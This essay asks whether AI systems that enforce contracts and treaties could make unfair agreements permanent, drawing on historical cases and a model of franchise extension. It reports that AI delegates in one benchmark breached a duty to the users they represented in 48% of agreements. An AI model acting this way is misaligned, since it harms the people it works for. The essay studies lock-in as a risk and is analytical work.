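# Automated enforcement and the permanence of unfair agreements between parties represented by AI

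## Why might enforcement by AI make an unfair agreement permanent?

Automated enforcement uses software to check whether the parties to an agreement are keeping its terms, and to carry out those terms without waiting for anyone to comply. A bank's standing order is an old, simple example, since it pays the rent whether or not the tenant remembers. AI agents, which can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, could extend the practice to agreements that need judgement, including contracts between companies and treaties between states. Such agreements would be harder to break. Some of them would also be unfair, and people have often got out of unfair agreements by breaking them.

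Suppose two states share a river that yields 100 units of water a year. Without an agreement, the upstream state, which is stronger, can take 70 units, the downstream state gets 10, and 20 are wasted through sabotage and emergency works. Economists call what a party would get if it had no agreement, or left the one it has, its outside option. The two states sign a treaty that gives the upstream state 80 units a year and the downstream state 20, forever, which leaves each 10 units better off. Neither trusts the other to keep its word, but both trust the AI systems that run the sluice gates, which their engineers inspected together. Neither government can order these systems to depart from the treaty.

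Thirty years later, the downstream state has grown rich and well armed. In a fight over the river, it would now get 35 units and the upstream state 45. Under an ordinary treaty, the downstream state could end the 80/20 split by threatening to walk out. The threat would be believable because 35 is more than 20, and the upstream state would settle for something like 55 units, leaving 45 for the downstream state, because 55 is still more than it would get from a fight. But if AI systems control the gates, walking out achieves nothing, and the downstream state receives 20 units that year and every year after.

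Some economic models assume limited commitment, in which a party leaves whenever its outside option is better than the deal. Others assume full commitment, in which parties keep their promises whatever happens later. Perfect enforcement is the limiting case in which no party can break an agreement or escape its terms. It would make full commitment an accurate description of real agreements, not just a convenient assumption.

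### Why people want deals they cannot break

Many deals that both sides want never happen because one side cannot assure the other that it will keep its part later. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, reproduced this commitment problem with language models playing a board game. Two players cross a grid by paying coloured chips, and each starts without one of the two main colours. A player can promise to pay for the other's later moves, but nothing enforces the promise. Averaged over six models, players failed to keep 32% of these promises when they fell due, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because they had run out of chips.

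The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move about who would pay for which squares, and the game executed it automatically. The pair's combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player could finish alone, the weaker player scored 68% more than without a contract, while the stronger player did about as well as before. All six models are well behind today's best and each played only against a copy of itself, so the direction of the result matters more than the figures. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that enforcement simply serves the stronger party.

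The stakes could be far larger between states. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers, each with an even chance of using advanced AI to leave the other far behind. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power values resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase matters equally, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, because half of log 10,000 plus half of log 1 is log 100. An even split would give each of them 5,000, so both should strongly prefer it to the gamble. But once one power can see that it is going to win, it does better by defecting, and no court has authority over it.

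GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* points out that the prospect of radical change is the reason to make agreements in advance, but also makes it hard for the parties to know what they are agreeing to.

### Krier's case for bargaining through AI

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes the hopeful case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle on a payment between themselves if bargaining cost little. Usually, though, finding everyone affected, agreeing terms and enforcing them costs more than the deal is worth, so a government imposes a blanket rule.

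Krier would give each person an AI delegate, an AI agent that negotiates or acts for one party in that party's interests. The delegate of a family with an asthmatic child would quote a price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and a truck's delegate would pay it or choose another route. Reputation systems and automated escrow, which holds the money until both sides have performed, would enforce deals too small for a court. Enforcement would ideally shrink to a "near-instantaneous computational verification". The delegates of 10,000 residents could also form a coalition almost at once and name a single price to a factory that wants to raise its emissions. This matters for fairness because scattered people with small individual stakes rarely organise.

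Basic AI delegates already work. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human approving any of them. Their loyalty is less certain. When *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) put open-weight models in charge of users' disputes and sales, 48% of the agreements they reached breached a duty. But the argument about permanence applies even to loyal delegates, and is clearest when every AI system does exactly what its principals asked.

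Lower bargaining costs also leave open who benefits. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to sharply reduce the cost of enforcing commitments, but they stress that greater efficiency does not determine how the parties divide the gains. Krier concedes much the same. Someone has to decide whether a factory starts with a right to pollute or its neighbours start with a right to clean air, and that choice determines who ends up richer. Krier leaves the choice to existing law and democratic politics. He also keeps courts and a state to back the contracts, so he is not proposing perfect enforcement.

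He expects some rules, such as basic property rights and contract enforcement, to become fixed by mutual agreement, while noise limits and parking rules stay open to constant renegotiation. This is a problem because the fixed rules would determine what each party starts with.

Krier also discusses what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem problem. People who hold political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later, because nobody can enforce a contract against the sovereign. Krier proposes transparency and automated auditing. A more drastic solution would be AI systems that bind the state itself, like the agents proposed in *Treaty-Following AI*, which refuse to breach a designated treaty. Such systems would let a government make promises its citizens could rely on, but they would also hold citizens, or a weaker neighbour, to whatever concessions the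 government had extracted from them.

### Two senses of "unfair"

An agreement is unfair in origin if one side signed under coercion or bargained from an unjust starting point. It is lopsided if it merely gives one side much less than the other. The river treaty is clearly lopsided, but the numbers don't show how the upstream state gained its strength, which determines whether the treaty is also unfair in origin. It is if that state seized the headwaters ten years before the signing, but perhaps not if its strength comes from geography.

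Many real cases are less clear. In Krier's own example, a poor farmer sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs the cash now. Nobody threatens him, and he prefers the money to the clean air. Apart from the lopsided terms, the only possible complaint is about how he came to be poor. Courts can release a party on grounds of duress, mistake or unconscionability (terms so one-sided that a court will not uphold them), but Forethought notes that they can do so only in fairly extreme cases, and that poor judgement alone is not enough.

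AI delegates could produce many lopsided deals without coercion. When Wyse and colleagues had players bargain over points for finishing instead of over squares, only one player got any points from the other on 39% of the unequal boards. In some of Anthropic's trial markets, a stronger model represented some people and a weaker model represented others. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, against a median price of $12. Participants rated the deals equally fair whichever model had represented them.

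In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean gaps in power and outcomes caused by unequal access to capable agents. People can dispute whether such a gap makes a deal unfair from the start, just as they can dispute whether a litigant with a bad lawyer had a fair trial. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists possible remedies, including Krier's publicly funded baseline agents and credentials for matching agents of similar ability, but expects no easy solution.

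Whether an unfair agreement should be permanent depends partly on whether the unfairness lies in its terms or its origin. A lopsided deal may be the best one available to both sides, and the weaker side may have wanted it to be binding. If the deal is unfair in origin, the signature is a much weaker reason to enforce it, and there is a strong case for allowing a review. Automated enforcement will not distinguish between the two by default. A system that runs sluice gates measures how much water has passed. It will not check whether a minister signed with foreign troops on the border unless the drafters made that a condition, and the side with the troops helped draft the agreement and had a reason to leave that condition out.

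### What perfect enforcement blocks and what it permits

Parties to a perfectly enforced treaty can still revise it by consent, meaning that every party accepts the change. Perfect enforcement rules out unilateral revision, in which one party forces a change on another by default, exit, revolt or threat. The move to 55 and 45 in the river case counts as unilateral even though both governments would have signed the new text, because the upstream state would have signed only to avoid a walkout.

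Suppose engineers find a reservoir site that would raise the river's yield from 100 units to 120. Both states want the reservoir, so both instruct the AI systems to apply new terms. If they share the extra water evenly, they end up with 90 and 30. Perfect enforcement does not hinder changes that benefit both sides, and it may even make them easier, because neither side need worry that the other will use the talks to reopen the rest of the agreement.

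A proposal to divide the original 100 units 60/40, by contrast, would only redistribute them, since the downstream state would gain exactly what the upstream state lost. The upstream state might still agree if its voters came to find the treaty shameful, or if the downstream state offered something in return that the upstream state valued at more than 20 units, such as access to a port. But the decision belongs to the upstream state, which benefits from the existing division.

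The enforced treaty has also become each side's outside option in every later negotiation. The reservoir talks therefore began from 80 and 20, although the balance of force at that point would have implied 45 and 35. The treaty thus sets a lasting floor under each side's allotment rather than a fixed ratio. The downstream state's share rose from 20% to 25%, but only because there was new water to divide.

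The floor also protects the weaker side. If the upstream state had instead grown strong enough to take 90 units by force, an ordinary treaty would have given way in its favour, and only the automated gates would have kept the downstream state's 20 units flowing. Forethought raises the same worry about agreements that expire, since the new terms will reflect any power one party has gained by the renewal date.

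Parties can also consent in advance through a reopening clause, which requires or allows renegotiation on a stated date or under a stated condition. But the stronger side has to accept the clause at signing, when it has the least need to.

### The argument in premises

1. When unfair settlements came undone in the past, it was largely because someone could break them. This stands or falls on how people actually undid them. It also takes for granted that breakable deals served the weaker side, and so it matters whether the inability to make binding promises helps that side or hurts it.
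2. AI systems could make agreements that no party can break. The test is whether AI agents can do this against a party that is powerful, ingenious and wants to get out.
3. Parties able to bind themselves permanently would choose to. Some writers expect rivals to prefer a final settlement to endless competition, but a party that expects to grow stronger has a reason to refuse, so whether the parties would choose permanence needs its own answer.
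4. The terms of an agreement reflect each side's power when they sign it. What happens to each side's share when a deal binds forever is the test here, because a party that knows it can never leave may hold out for more at the start.
5. A side that gains from the terms will seldom give up the gain without pressure. The history of past settlements bears on this as well. So does the question of when a binding agreement should be open to revision, and how the parties could build that in.

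If all five hold, the agreement would continue to reflect the distribution of power at the signing even after the stronger party had lost its advantage. Evidence on who gains and who loses from stronger enforcement bears directly on that conclusion.

The conclusion describes a lock-in, an event after which some feature of society is very unlikely to change for a long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) attributes the constant change in past societies, which might seem to rule out lock-in, to causes that technology could remove. Rulers died, could not fix the values of the next generation, and could not set up institutions that would reliably represent their goals after their deaths. The essay compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles into one slot.

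That is a fair answer to the claim that change must go on forever, but it gives much less reason to think that change will stop at any particular agreement. Forethought first develops its scenario for a single dominant power enforcing a constitution, then extends it to treaties between states. Other states, other resources and new inventions can all affect what a river treaty is worth. Cheap desalination, for example, could make the 80/20 split worth very little even while it remained in force.

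## How were unfair settlements undone in the past?

Maurer and Yu argue in *The Big Ditch*, their economic history of the Panama Canal, that the canal had lost its strategic and economic value by the 1970s, when the United States agreed to give it up. If that fully explained the handover, the case would count against the argument's first premise, that unfair settlements came undone largely because someone could break them. But Panama had also spent decades making it harder for the United States to keep the old treaty.

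### The Panama Canal

Panama's envoy signed the canal treaty on 18 November 1903, fifteen days after the country became independent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1978 Panama Canal Treaties* recounts that the US Navy had stopped Colombia, which had ruled the isthmus until then, from landing troops to put down the separatists. The envoy, Philippe Bunau-Varilla, was a Frenchman who held shares in the company whose unfinished canal the United States was about to buy.

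Under the *Isthmian Canal Convention* (1903), Panama granted the United States a zone ten miles wide "in perpetuity", with all the rights it would have as sovereign, in exchange for $10 million in gold and, starting nine years later, $250,000 a year. Article 24 provided that no change in Panama's government, laws or treaties could affect American rights without American consent, an attempt to rule out unilateral revision by wording alone. *What T. R. Took* (Maurer and Yu, 2008) concludes that the threat of force got the United States a much better deal than it could have negotiated otherwise, which would make the treaty unfair in how it was obtained as well as one-sided in its terms.

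Agreements in 1936, 1942 and 1955 adjusted the terms but did not change the perpetual grant. In January 1964, Panamanian students marched on the zone because a high school there would not fly their flag beside the American one. Three days of riots killed at least 20 people, according to the National Archives' *The Panama Canal*, and Panama broke off relations. By December President Johnson had promised a new treaty, though State Department officials still hoped that some "more or less meaningless concessions" would keep the Panamanians quiet for a few years. Panama's National Assembly did not ratify the 1967 drafts, which recognised Panama's sovereignty over the zone but kept the American bases.

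General Omar Torrijos, who came to power after a coup in 1968, pushed harder. Early in 1973 he told a former US ambassador that two elite battalions were ready to move against the Canal Zone, and McClintock, writing from the embassy in Venezuela, passed the threat on to Washington. That March Torrijos brought the UN Security Council to Panama City. *Putting the Canal on the Map* describes this as a strategy for turning a dispute between two countries into an international one. The United States vetoed the resulting resolution, despite an earlier warning in *Telegram From the Embassy in Panama to the Department of State* that Torrijos might respond to a veto with violence.

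President Carter no longer thought the canal vital, and he worried that keeping it would damage relations across Latin America. The treaties he signed in 1977 ended the 1903 terms after 74 years and promised Panama full control of the canal by the end of 1999. In a poll that September, 50% of Americans opposed the treaties and 23% supported them. The Senate approved the first treaty by 68 votes to 32, one more than it needed.

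Panama never broke the 1903 treaty. It could not have beaten the US Army, but it could make the old terms harder for the United States to keep while the canal was losing value, and the United States signed new ones. Automated defences might have dealt with the two battalions, but they would not have helped America's standing in Latin America. That kind of pressure comes from outside an agreement, and it isn't obvious that perfect enforcement would stop it.

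The 1977 settlement also has a perpetual clause, under which the United States kept a permanent right to defend the canal's neutrality. Panama now has the most to gain from an unbreakable treaty. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that his administration would be reclaiming the canal.

### Oil concessions and the obsolescing bargain

Iran broke the oil deal it made in 1901, when the shah's government gave William Knox D'Arcy, a British financier, exclusive rights to the oil and gas in most of the country for sixty years. In return, the government was to receive £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16% of annual profits. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* reports that large bribes to Persian officials had helped secure the deal.

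Nobody had yet found oil there in commercial quantities, so the terms may have been reasonable for the risk. They looked much worse once the oil was flowing. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, described this pattern in 1971 and called it the obsolescing bargain. Suppose an oilfield costs £10 million to develop and then earns £3 million a year above its running costs. Before spending anything, the company will insist on keeping enough of the £3 million to get its £10 million back, and it can invest in another country if the state refuses. Once the wells are in, the company can't recover the £10 million by leaving. It will stay even if the state takes £2.9 million a year, because £100,000 is better than nothing. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as becoming hostages.

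Iran took a long time to use this advantage, and its first attempt went badly. Reza Shah cancelled the concession in 1932, but a year later he accepted a replacement that moved the end date from 1961 to 1993 in exchange for a guaranteed minimum income. In 1951 parliament nationalised the industry. Britain organised a boycott that stopped nearly all of Iran's oil exports, and in 1953 American and British intelligence helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh.

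Even then the company did not get its old terms back. A consortium of Western companies took over the oilfields in 1954 and Iran received 50% of the profits, according to Milestone Documents' *D'Arcy Concession*. After the 1979 revolution, the new government took the remaining British assets.

Default got Iran a much larger share, but only after half a century and terrible hardship. This was possible because the wells were in Iran, where the government could send people to occupy them. Investment treaties, which let companies claim damages from states before international tribunals, have since made default more expensive.

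### French feudal dues

French peasants got rid of centuries-old dues in only four years. In 1789 most peasants owed payments to a lord even on land they could sell or leave to their children. They usually owed a small annual rent and a fee when the land changed hands, and often a share of the crop as well. Many villagers also had to pay to use the lord's mill or oven. Nobody alive had agreed to these dues, but the lords held them as property and kept registers of who owed what.

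In the summer of 1789, with bread short and royal authority collapsing, French peasants in several provinces attacked country houses and burned the registers of feudal dues. On the night of 4 August, nobles and clergy in the National Assembly renounced their privileges one after another. A week later, the Assembly declared by decree that it had entirely destroyed the feudal regime.

The Assembly cancelled without compensation only the dues that it traced to serfdom. It treated the rest, including most of the valuable ones, as legitimate property that peasants would have to buy out. In May 1790 it set the price at 20 times the annual value for dues in money and 25 times for dues in crops. A peasant who owed 10 livres a year therefore had to pay 200 livres to end the obligation, and had to keep paying the 10 each year until he did.

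Few peasants bought out their dues, and a great many stopped paying. Risings continued in the countryside, and the authorities lacked the troops to collect the dues and, in many villages, officials willing to try. In August 1792, after the monarchy fell, legislators shifted the burden of proof to the lords, who could claim most dues only by producing the original title. In July 1793 the Convention abolished the remaining dues without compensation and ordered the titles burned.

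The Assembly's scheme of 1790 resembled revision by consent, since each lord would have given up his rights for a price. It would have left the lords about as rich as before. The peasants did better because they could refuse to pay, but most of the gains went to those who owned their plots. Landlords could often raise their tenants' rent to recover the difference.

### English wage laws after the Black Death

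The plague killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349, and the surviving labourers could ask for much higher wages. The crown responded with an ordinance in 1349, and Parliament followed with the Statute of Labourers in 1351. These laws held wages to the rates customary before the plague and required most people without land or a trade to accept any work offered. Labourers who left before their term ended could go to prison. Employers imposed this settlement through Parliament, and the labourers had no say in it.

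Justices enforced the law vigorously at first, and in 1352 they fined thousands of people in Essex alone. But at harvest a landowner did better to pay an illegal wage than to let the crop rot, and labourers knew that the next manor was short of workers too. Employers disguised the extra pay as meals, gifts or wages for days nobody had worked. In 1390 Parliament dropped the single national wage scale and let local justices set rates according to the price of food. By the mid-fifteenth century, a building worker's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as before the plague.

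Much of this would have happened without the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, which the crown crushed. Some of the landowners the wage cap was supposed to benefit helped undo it. Like members of a cartel, each wanted the others to keep to the legal rate but did best by quietly paying more. A payroll system that refused any payment above that rate would have held them all to it. Of the four cases, this is the one where automation would have made the most difference, because the cap could fail without force as long as it was easy to ignore.

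But the decay was partial. Parliament kept passing wage laws, the last of which stayed in force until 1813, and English workers could still be jailed for breaking an employment contract until 1875.

### How often ordinary agreements change

Historians write about these cases because they were dramatic. Studies that start from a list of all agreements of a given kind give a better idea of how common revision is.

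Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, examined nearly 1,000 contracts under which Latin American governments handed roads, ports, water systems and other services to private operators between the mid-1980s and 2000. *Renegotiations* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2014) cites his finding that the parties renegotiated 54.4% of the transport contracts. In water and sanitation, they renegotiated 74.4%. Renegotiation came, on average, just over two years after the award, although the contracts were meant to last for decades. In a later count for Latin America and the Caribbean, hosted by the International Transport Forum, the share renegotiated was 68% across all sectors, and the average time to renegotiation was one year.

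In Guasch's data, operators requested about three in five of the renegotiations, governments requested about a quarter, and both sides requested the rest. About three in five renegotiations raised charges for users, while one in five lowered them. Operators also frequently won permission to delay or reduce the investments they had promised.

This is nearly the reverse of Vernon's account, in which the company is stuck once it has invested and the state can force worse terms on it. A government that has handed over its water supply is also stuck, because it cannot interrupt the supply while it holds another auction. Some companies seem to have understood this and bid low to win the contract, expecting to improve the terms afterwards. It is debatable whether the operator was stronger than the state, but it was certainly stronger than the households paying the higher charges.

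Constitutions are agreements about power, and they are also short-lived. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, find that only half last more than nineteen years, and *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean lifespan of 17 years since 1789. The risk of replacement appears to fall for constitutions that survive their early years. According to a passage from the book published in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the yearly risk peaks at about 27 in 1,000 when a constitution is fifteen years old, then falls to about 20 in 1,000 by the age of fifty.

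Those rates are hard to reconcile with the nineteen-year figure. Even if the annual risk stayed at its peak of 27 in 1,000, half of all constitutions would still be in force after 25 years. The way the risk rises and falls over time is probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

The reasons constitutions are replaced matter more here than exactly how long they last. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) treat ambitious executives as a main threat to constitutions, alongside shocks such as wars. A president who replaces the constitution to escape a term limit revises an agreement in a way that harms the people the limit protected. Neither dataset measures fairness, so neither can show what share of revisions helped the weaker side. Together, they show that frequent revision is compatible with the stronger side making most of the changes.

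### Protections that weak enforcement undid

In 1868 the United States signed a treaty with the Sioux at Fort Laramie after a war the army had failed to win. The government agreed to abandon its forts along a disputed trail. It also set aside a reservation covering what is now South Dakota west of the Missouri, including the Black Hills, and promised to keep outsiders off it. No later surrender of land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed.

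The treaty held until 1874, when an army expedition reported gold in the Black Hills and prospectors rushed in. Soldiers turned some of them back at first, but late in 1875 President Grant's administration quietly told the army to stop. War followed in 1876. Congress then refused to pay for rations, which the Sioux by now depended on, unless they gave up the hills. Government commissioners got signatures from only about a tenth of the adult Sioux men, and in 1877 Congress took the land anyway.

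The United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, nine years after signing the treaty that reserved the land for them. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused to collect because they want the land. Perfect enforcement of the 1868 treaty would have kept the prospectors out and blocked any transfer of the land that three-quarters of adult Sioux men had not signed.

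Black voters in the American South lost their protection more slowly. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Congress passed laws to enforce it, and for a few years federal prosecutors and soldiers broke up the Ku Klux Klan in places such as South Carolina. Then Northern support faded. The Supreme Court narrowed the enforcement laws in 1876, and the following year President Hayes withdrew the troops guarding the last Republican state governments in the South.

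White Democrats had already used violence and fraud to keep Black citizens from voting, and from 1890 they added poll taxes, literacy tests and new state constitutions. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 in 1900. The Fifteenth Amendment remained law throughout, but effective federal protection did not return until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

The lapse resembles what happened to the English wage cap, except in who benefited. In each case the rule remained law while enforcement failed, and the balance of power determined what replaced it. English labourers had gained power because they had become scarce, but the Sioux were weaker in 1877 than in 1868, and Black Southerners were weaker once the soldiers had left. Being able to break an agreement therefore helps the weaker side only if that side has gained power since the signing, or if the stronger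 side has stopped caring about the terms.

The first premise is therefore only partly true. People did escape unfair settlements by breaking them, and Iran and France are clear examples. But the ability to break settlements did not generally favor the weak.

### Enforcers, mortality and outside rivals

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) offers a way to ask which of these routes could survive the arrival of advanced AI. It examines why the governments of sovereign states have failed to last, and names four causes that overlap:

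- foreign intervention
- the ageing and death of leaders and citizens
- new technologies that favour new values
- rebellion from within

It argues that each could play a much smaller part in future. It is about regimes rather than agreements, so the comparison is loose but still useful.

According to the essay, some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside, while others defeat forces that stay loyal. Replacing soldiers and police with loyal AI systems would rule out the first kind, and a large enough gap in power would rule out the second. French feudal dues collapsed partly because the people who were supposed to collect them would not or could not. Peasants also destroyed the registers of dues, which worked because a register might exist in only one copy. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort to destroy every copy could wipe out digital records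 stored in many places.

The Black Hills show that it matters who commands an enforcer, as well as whether it is loyal. The soldiers who stopped turning prospectors back were obeying orders. An AI system loyal to the US government would have done the same, perhaps more efficiently. Only an enforcer that the government could not command, like the systems running the sluice gates in the river example, would have protected the Sioux. *AGI and Lock-in* briefly describes a similar arrangement, in which parties with different values jointly design AI systems to embody a compromise and give them the military means to enforce it. The paper calls the idea speculative, and it is hard to imagine the United States agreeing to it in 1868.

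Death seems to have mattered less than one might expect. No ruler's death undid any of these settlements, although elections and coups replaced the people who had to defend them, and Carter's election clearly helped Panama. *AGI and Lock-in* reports a disagreement over how much the deaths of leaders matter in general. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, while an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only about four years longer. The plague changed England by killing so many people that workers became scarce, and a shortage with some other cause might have had the same effect.

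Outside rivals did more, both to undo settlements and to preserve them. Panama used Latin American opinion and the Security Council against the United States, while Britain and the United States used their intelligence services against Iran. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that such influences will disappear only if the world becomes highly unified, for instance under a world government. An enforced treaty between two states would not unify the world to that degree, so third countries could still punish or reward either party for keeping it.

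Of the four routes, refusal to pay and lax enforcement look the most vulnerable to automation, because they depend on people failing to collect or comply. Default on an oil concession is vulnerable to the extent that machines, rather than the host government's police, control the wells or the money. The pressure that led Washington to change its position on Panama looks the least vulnerable.

### Unfair deals that lasted

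These cases are a skewed sample. Historians have much more to write about when an unfair settlement is reversed than when it continues, because a reversal produces riots, speeches and a new treaty.

In 1903, the year of the Panama Canal treaty, the United States also leased land at Guantánamo Bay for a naval station from Cuba, another new and much weaker republic. The Congressional Research Service's *Naval Station Guantanamo Bay* explains that under a 1934 treaty, both governments must agree to change or end the lease, though the United States can also end it by leaving. After the 1959 revolution, Cuba's government rejected the lease and declined to cash the rent cheques. Cuba had a superpower ally for thirty years, which Panama never had, and still could not recover any of the land. The United States could hold a fenced base more easily than a canal through the middle of a country, and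 it had no friendship with Cuba to protect.

Haiti's case is worse. In 1825 France sent warships to demand 150 million francs, mostly to compensate former colonists for the plantations and slaves they had lost in the Haitian revolution. France reduced the total to 90 million in 1838, but Haiti still paid, borrowing heavily to do so, and did not finish repaying the associated loans until 1947.

Ordinary, weak enforcement was enough to keep both arrangements going for generations. If such cases are common, automation would change less than the famous reversals suggest, because many unfair deals were already close to permanent. Nobody has a complete list of past unfair agreements, so we can't calculate what fraction came undone. Even a complete list would leave out agreements that were never made because one side could not trust the other.

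## Does the inability to make binding promises help the weaker side?

When the stronger side cannot make a believable promise, it may have to offer the weaker side something better. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that poorer people in nineteenth-century Europe won the vote this way. Elites could expect poorer voters to tax the rich, but they extended the vote because they feared revolution. Promising the poor regular payments would have cost less, but the poor had no reason to think the payments would continue once the danger had passed. If this is right, a technology that made such promises believable might have left millions with payments but no vote.

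### Payments or the vote

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor are well enough organised to overthrow the elite only in some periods, perhaps because of a war or a slump. The elite moves first, and can either extend the vote or keep power and decide how much to tax itself for the benefit of the poor. The poor then choose whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds and leaves the elite with nothing, but it destroys part of the economy. If the elite extends the vote, it cannot take it back, and the poor set taxes from then on. Taxes have a ceiling whoever sets them, because above a certain rate people would switch to work that the state cannot tax.

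Suppose the economy produces 100 units of income per period. The poor receive 30 units without transfers and 50 if taxes are at the maximum, which poor voters would choose. A revolution would reduce income to 40 units per period, all going to the poor. Both sides value a unit next period at 0.9 of a unit now, so a steady income is worth ten times one period's amount. A threat of revolution exists today and will recur in each later period with probability 0.2.

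If the elite kept power and paid transfers only under threat, the poor would get 50 today. In each later period they would get 50 with probability 0.2 and 30 with probability 0.8, or 34 on average. All the later periods together are worth nine times one period's income, so the total is 50 + 9 × 34 = 356. A revolution is worth 400 to the poor, so they would revolt. The vote is worth 500 to them, which is enough to prevent a revolution, so the elite extends it rather than lose everything.

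The elite would do much better if it could make a binding promise. It would then need to give the poor only 40 units a period, which would leave them no worse off than a revolution would.

| Outcome | Value to the poor | Value to the elite |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers only under threat, if the poor accepted them | 356 | 644 |
| Revolution | 400 | 0 |
| The vote | 500 | 500 |
| Binding promise of 40 a period | 400 | 600 |

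The binding promise therefore leaves the poor 100 units worse off and without the vote. This assumes that the elite makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the poor can only accept or revolt. If the poor could reject the promise and still expect the vote, they would hold out for terms worth 500, and the elite's ability to bind itself would not make them worse off.

### How often the threat returns

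Transfers paid only under threat are worth more to the poor when threats are frequent. If the threat recurs with probability *q*, their value is 500 − 180 × (1 − *q*), which reaches 400 when *q* is about 0.44. Above that point, the elite can keep power by making transfers each time a threat arises.

A well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this could explain why Germany's rulers built a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote. Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, and Britain and France had weaker labour movements. The comparison is rough, because German men over 25 could already vote for the national parliament after 1870. But parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled voting in the countryside.

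Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later issued a correction to the paper. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), the correction concerns the proposition that contains this cutoff. The example shows one reason to be cautious about the cutoff. If everyone expects the elite to extend the vote at the next threat, the elite can pay the maximum transfer today and wait, because a full transfer now with the vote to follow is worth 449 to the poor, more than a revolution. But an elite that reasoned this way at every threat would never extend the vote, and the poor would be back to 356.

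If each side reacts only to present circumstances, the result lies somewhere between these extremes. With these numbers, the elite extends the vote at about one threat in four. At the other threats, it pays the maximum transfer and risks a revolt. The poor can then expect about 424 when a threat arises, so a binding promise would leave them 24 units worse off instead of 100.

Promises can also hold without an enforcer if people remember who broke them. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson consider an elite that keeps paying the poor in quiet periods because, if it stopped, the poor would revolt at the next threat unless they got the vote. In the example, the elite could pay 50 under threat and about 36 in quiet periods, which is worth 400 to the poor. During a quiet period, the elite expects 614 from keeping this promise and 571 from breaking it, so it would keep it. The poor would then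 get no more than an automated enforcer would have given them.

Both complications disappear when threats are rare enough. If *q* is below about 0.07, the poor would refuse to wait for the vote and the elite would be too tempted to stop paying in quiet periods, so the elite has to extend the vote at once. The elite's inability to bind itself therefore helps the poor most when they can seldom threaten it. A group that can threaten often may lose little or nothing from a binding promise.

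### When the poor would want a binding promise

Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) treats the same inability to promise as a source of waste. If Coase's argument about bargaining worked in politics, whoever held power would choose the policies that made society richest and then negotiate over the proceeds. Suppose a ruler blocks a railway because it would help his opponents organise. The people who want the railway could offer to pay him to allow it, or even to step down. But nothing stops him from seizing the railway's profits later if he stays in power, and he cannot make anyone keep paying him once he steps down, so the railway never gets built.

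Repression is wasteful in the same way. Suppose the elite in the example can make revolt impossible by spending 15 units every period on soldiers and informers. It then keeps 70 − 15 = 55 units, worth 550, so it prefers repression to the vote, and the poor are left with 300. A binding promise of 40 units a period would give the poor 400 and the elite 600. Both sides gain because the 15 units are no longer spent on repression.

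Whether a binding promise helps or hurts the poor therefore depends on the cost of repression. If repression costs more than 20 units a period, the elite would rather extend the vote than repress, and a binding promise makes the poor worse off. Between 10 and 20 units, the elite represses unless it can bind itself, and the poor gain 100 from the promise. Below 10 units, the elite represses whether or not it can make binding promises. Loyal AI police like those discussed in *AGI and Lock-in* could lower the cost that far, and better enforcement of agreements would then not help the poor.

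The figure of 400 also depends on the poor staying free to revolt. Perfect enforcement might bind them as well. The elite could then offer the poor a contract to give up revolt forever, and repress them if they refuse. Refusing would leave the poor with 300, so they would accept barely more than that, and the elite would keep almost all of the 150 units that repression would have wasted. The poor do much better if the enforcer can hold the elite to its promises but cannot stop a revolt.

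A laboratory experiment reported in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports the argument about waste. Groups reached better overall outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some players could commit and even when doing so meant handing over political power. But as the example shows, the weaker player can still get a worse deal when the overall outcome is better.

### The riots of 1830 and the Reform Act

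The Great Reform Act of 1832 changed electoral rules that had stood for nearly two centuries. Acemoglu and Robinson count it as an early concession to the threat of revolution. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tests whether that threat led people to support the Act.

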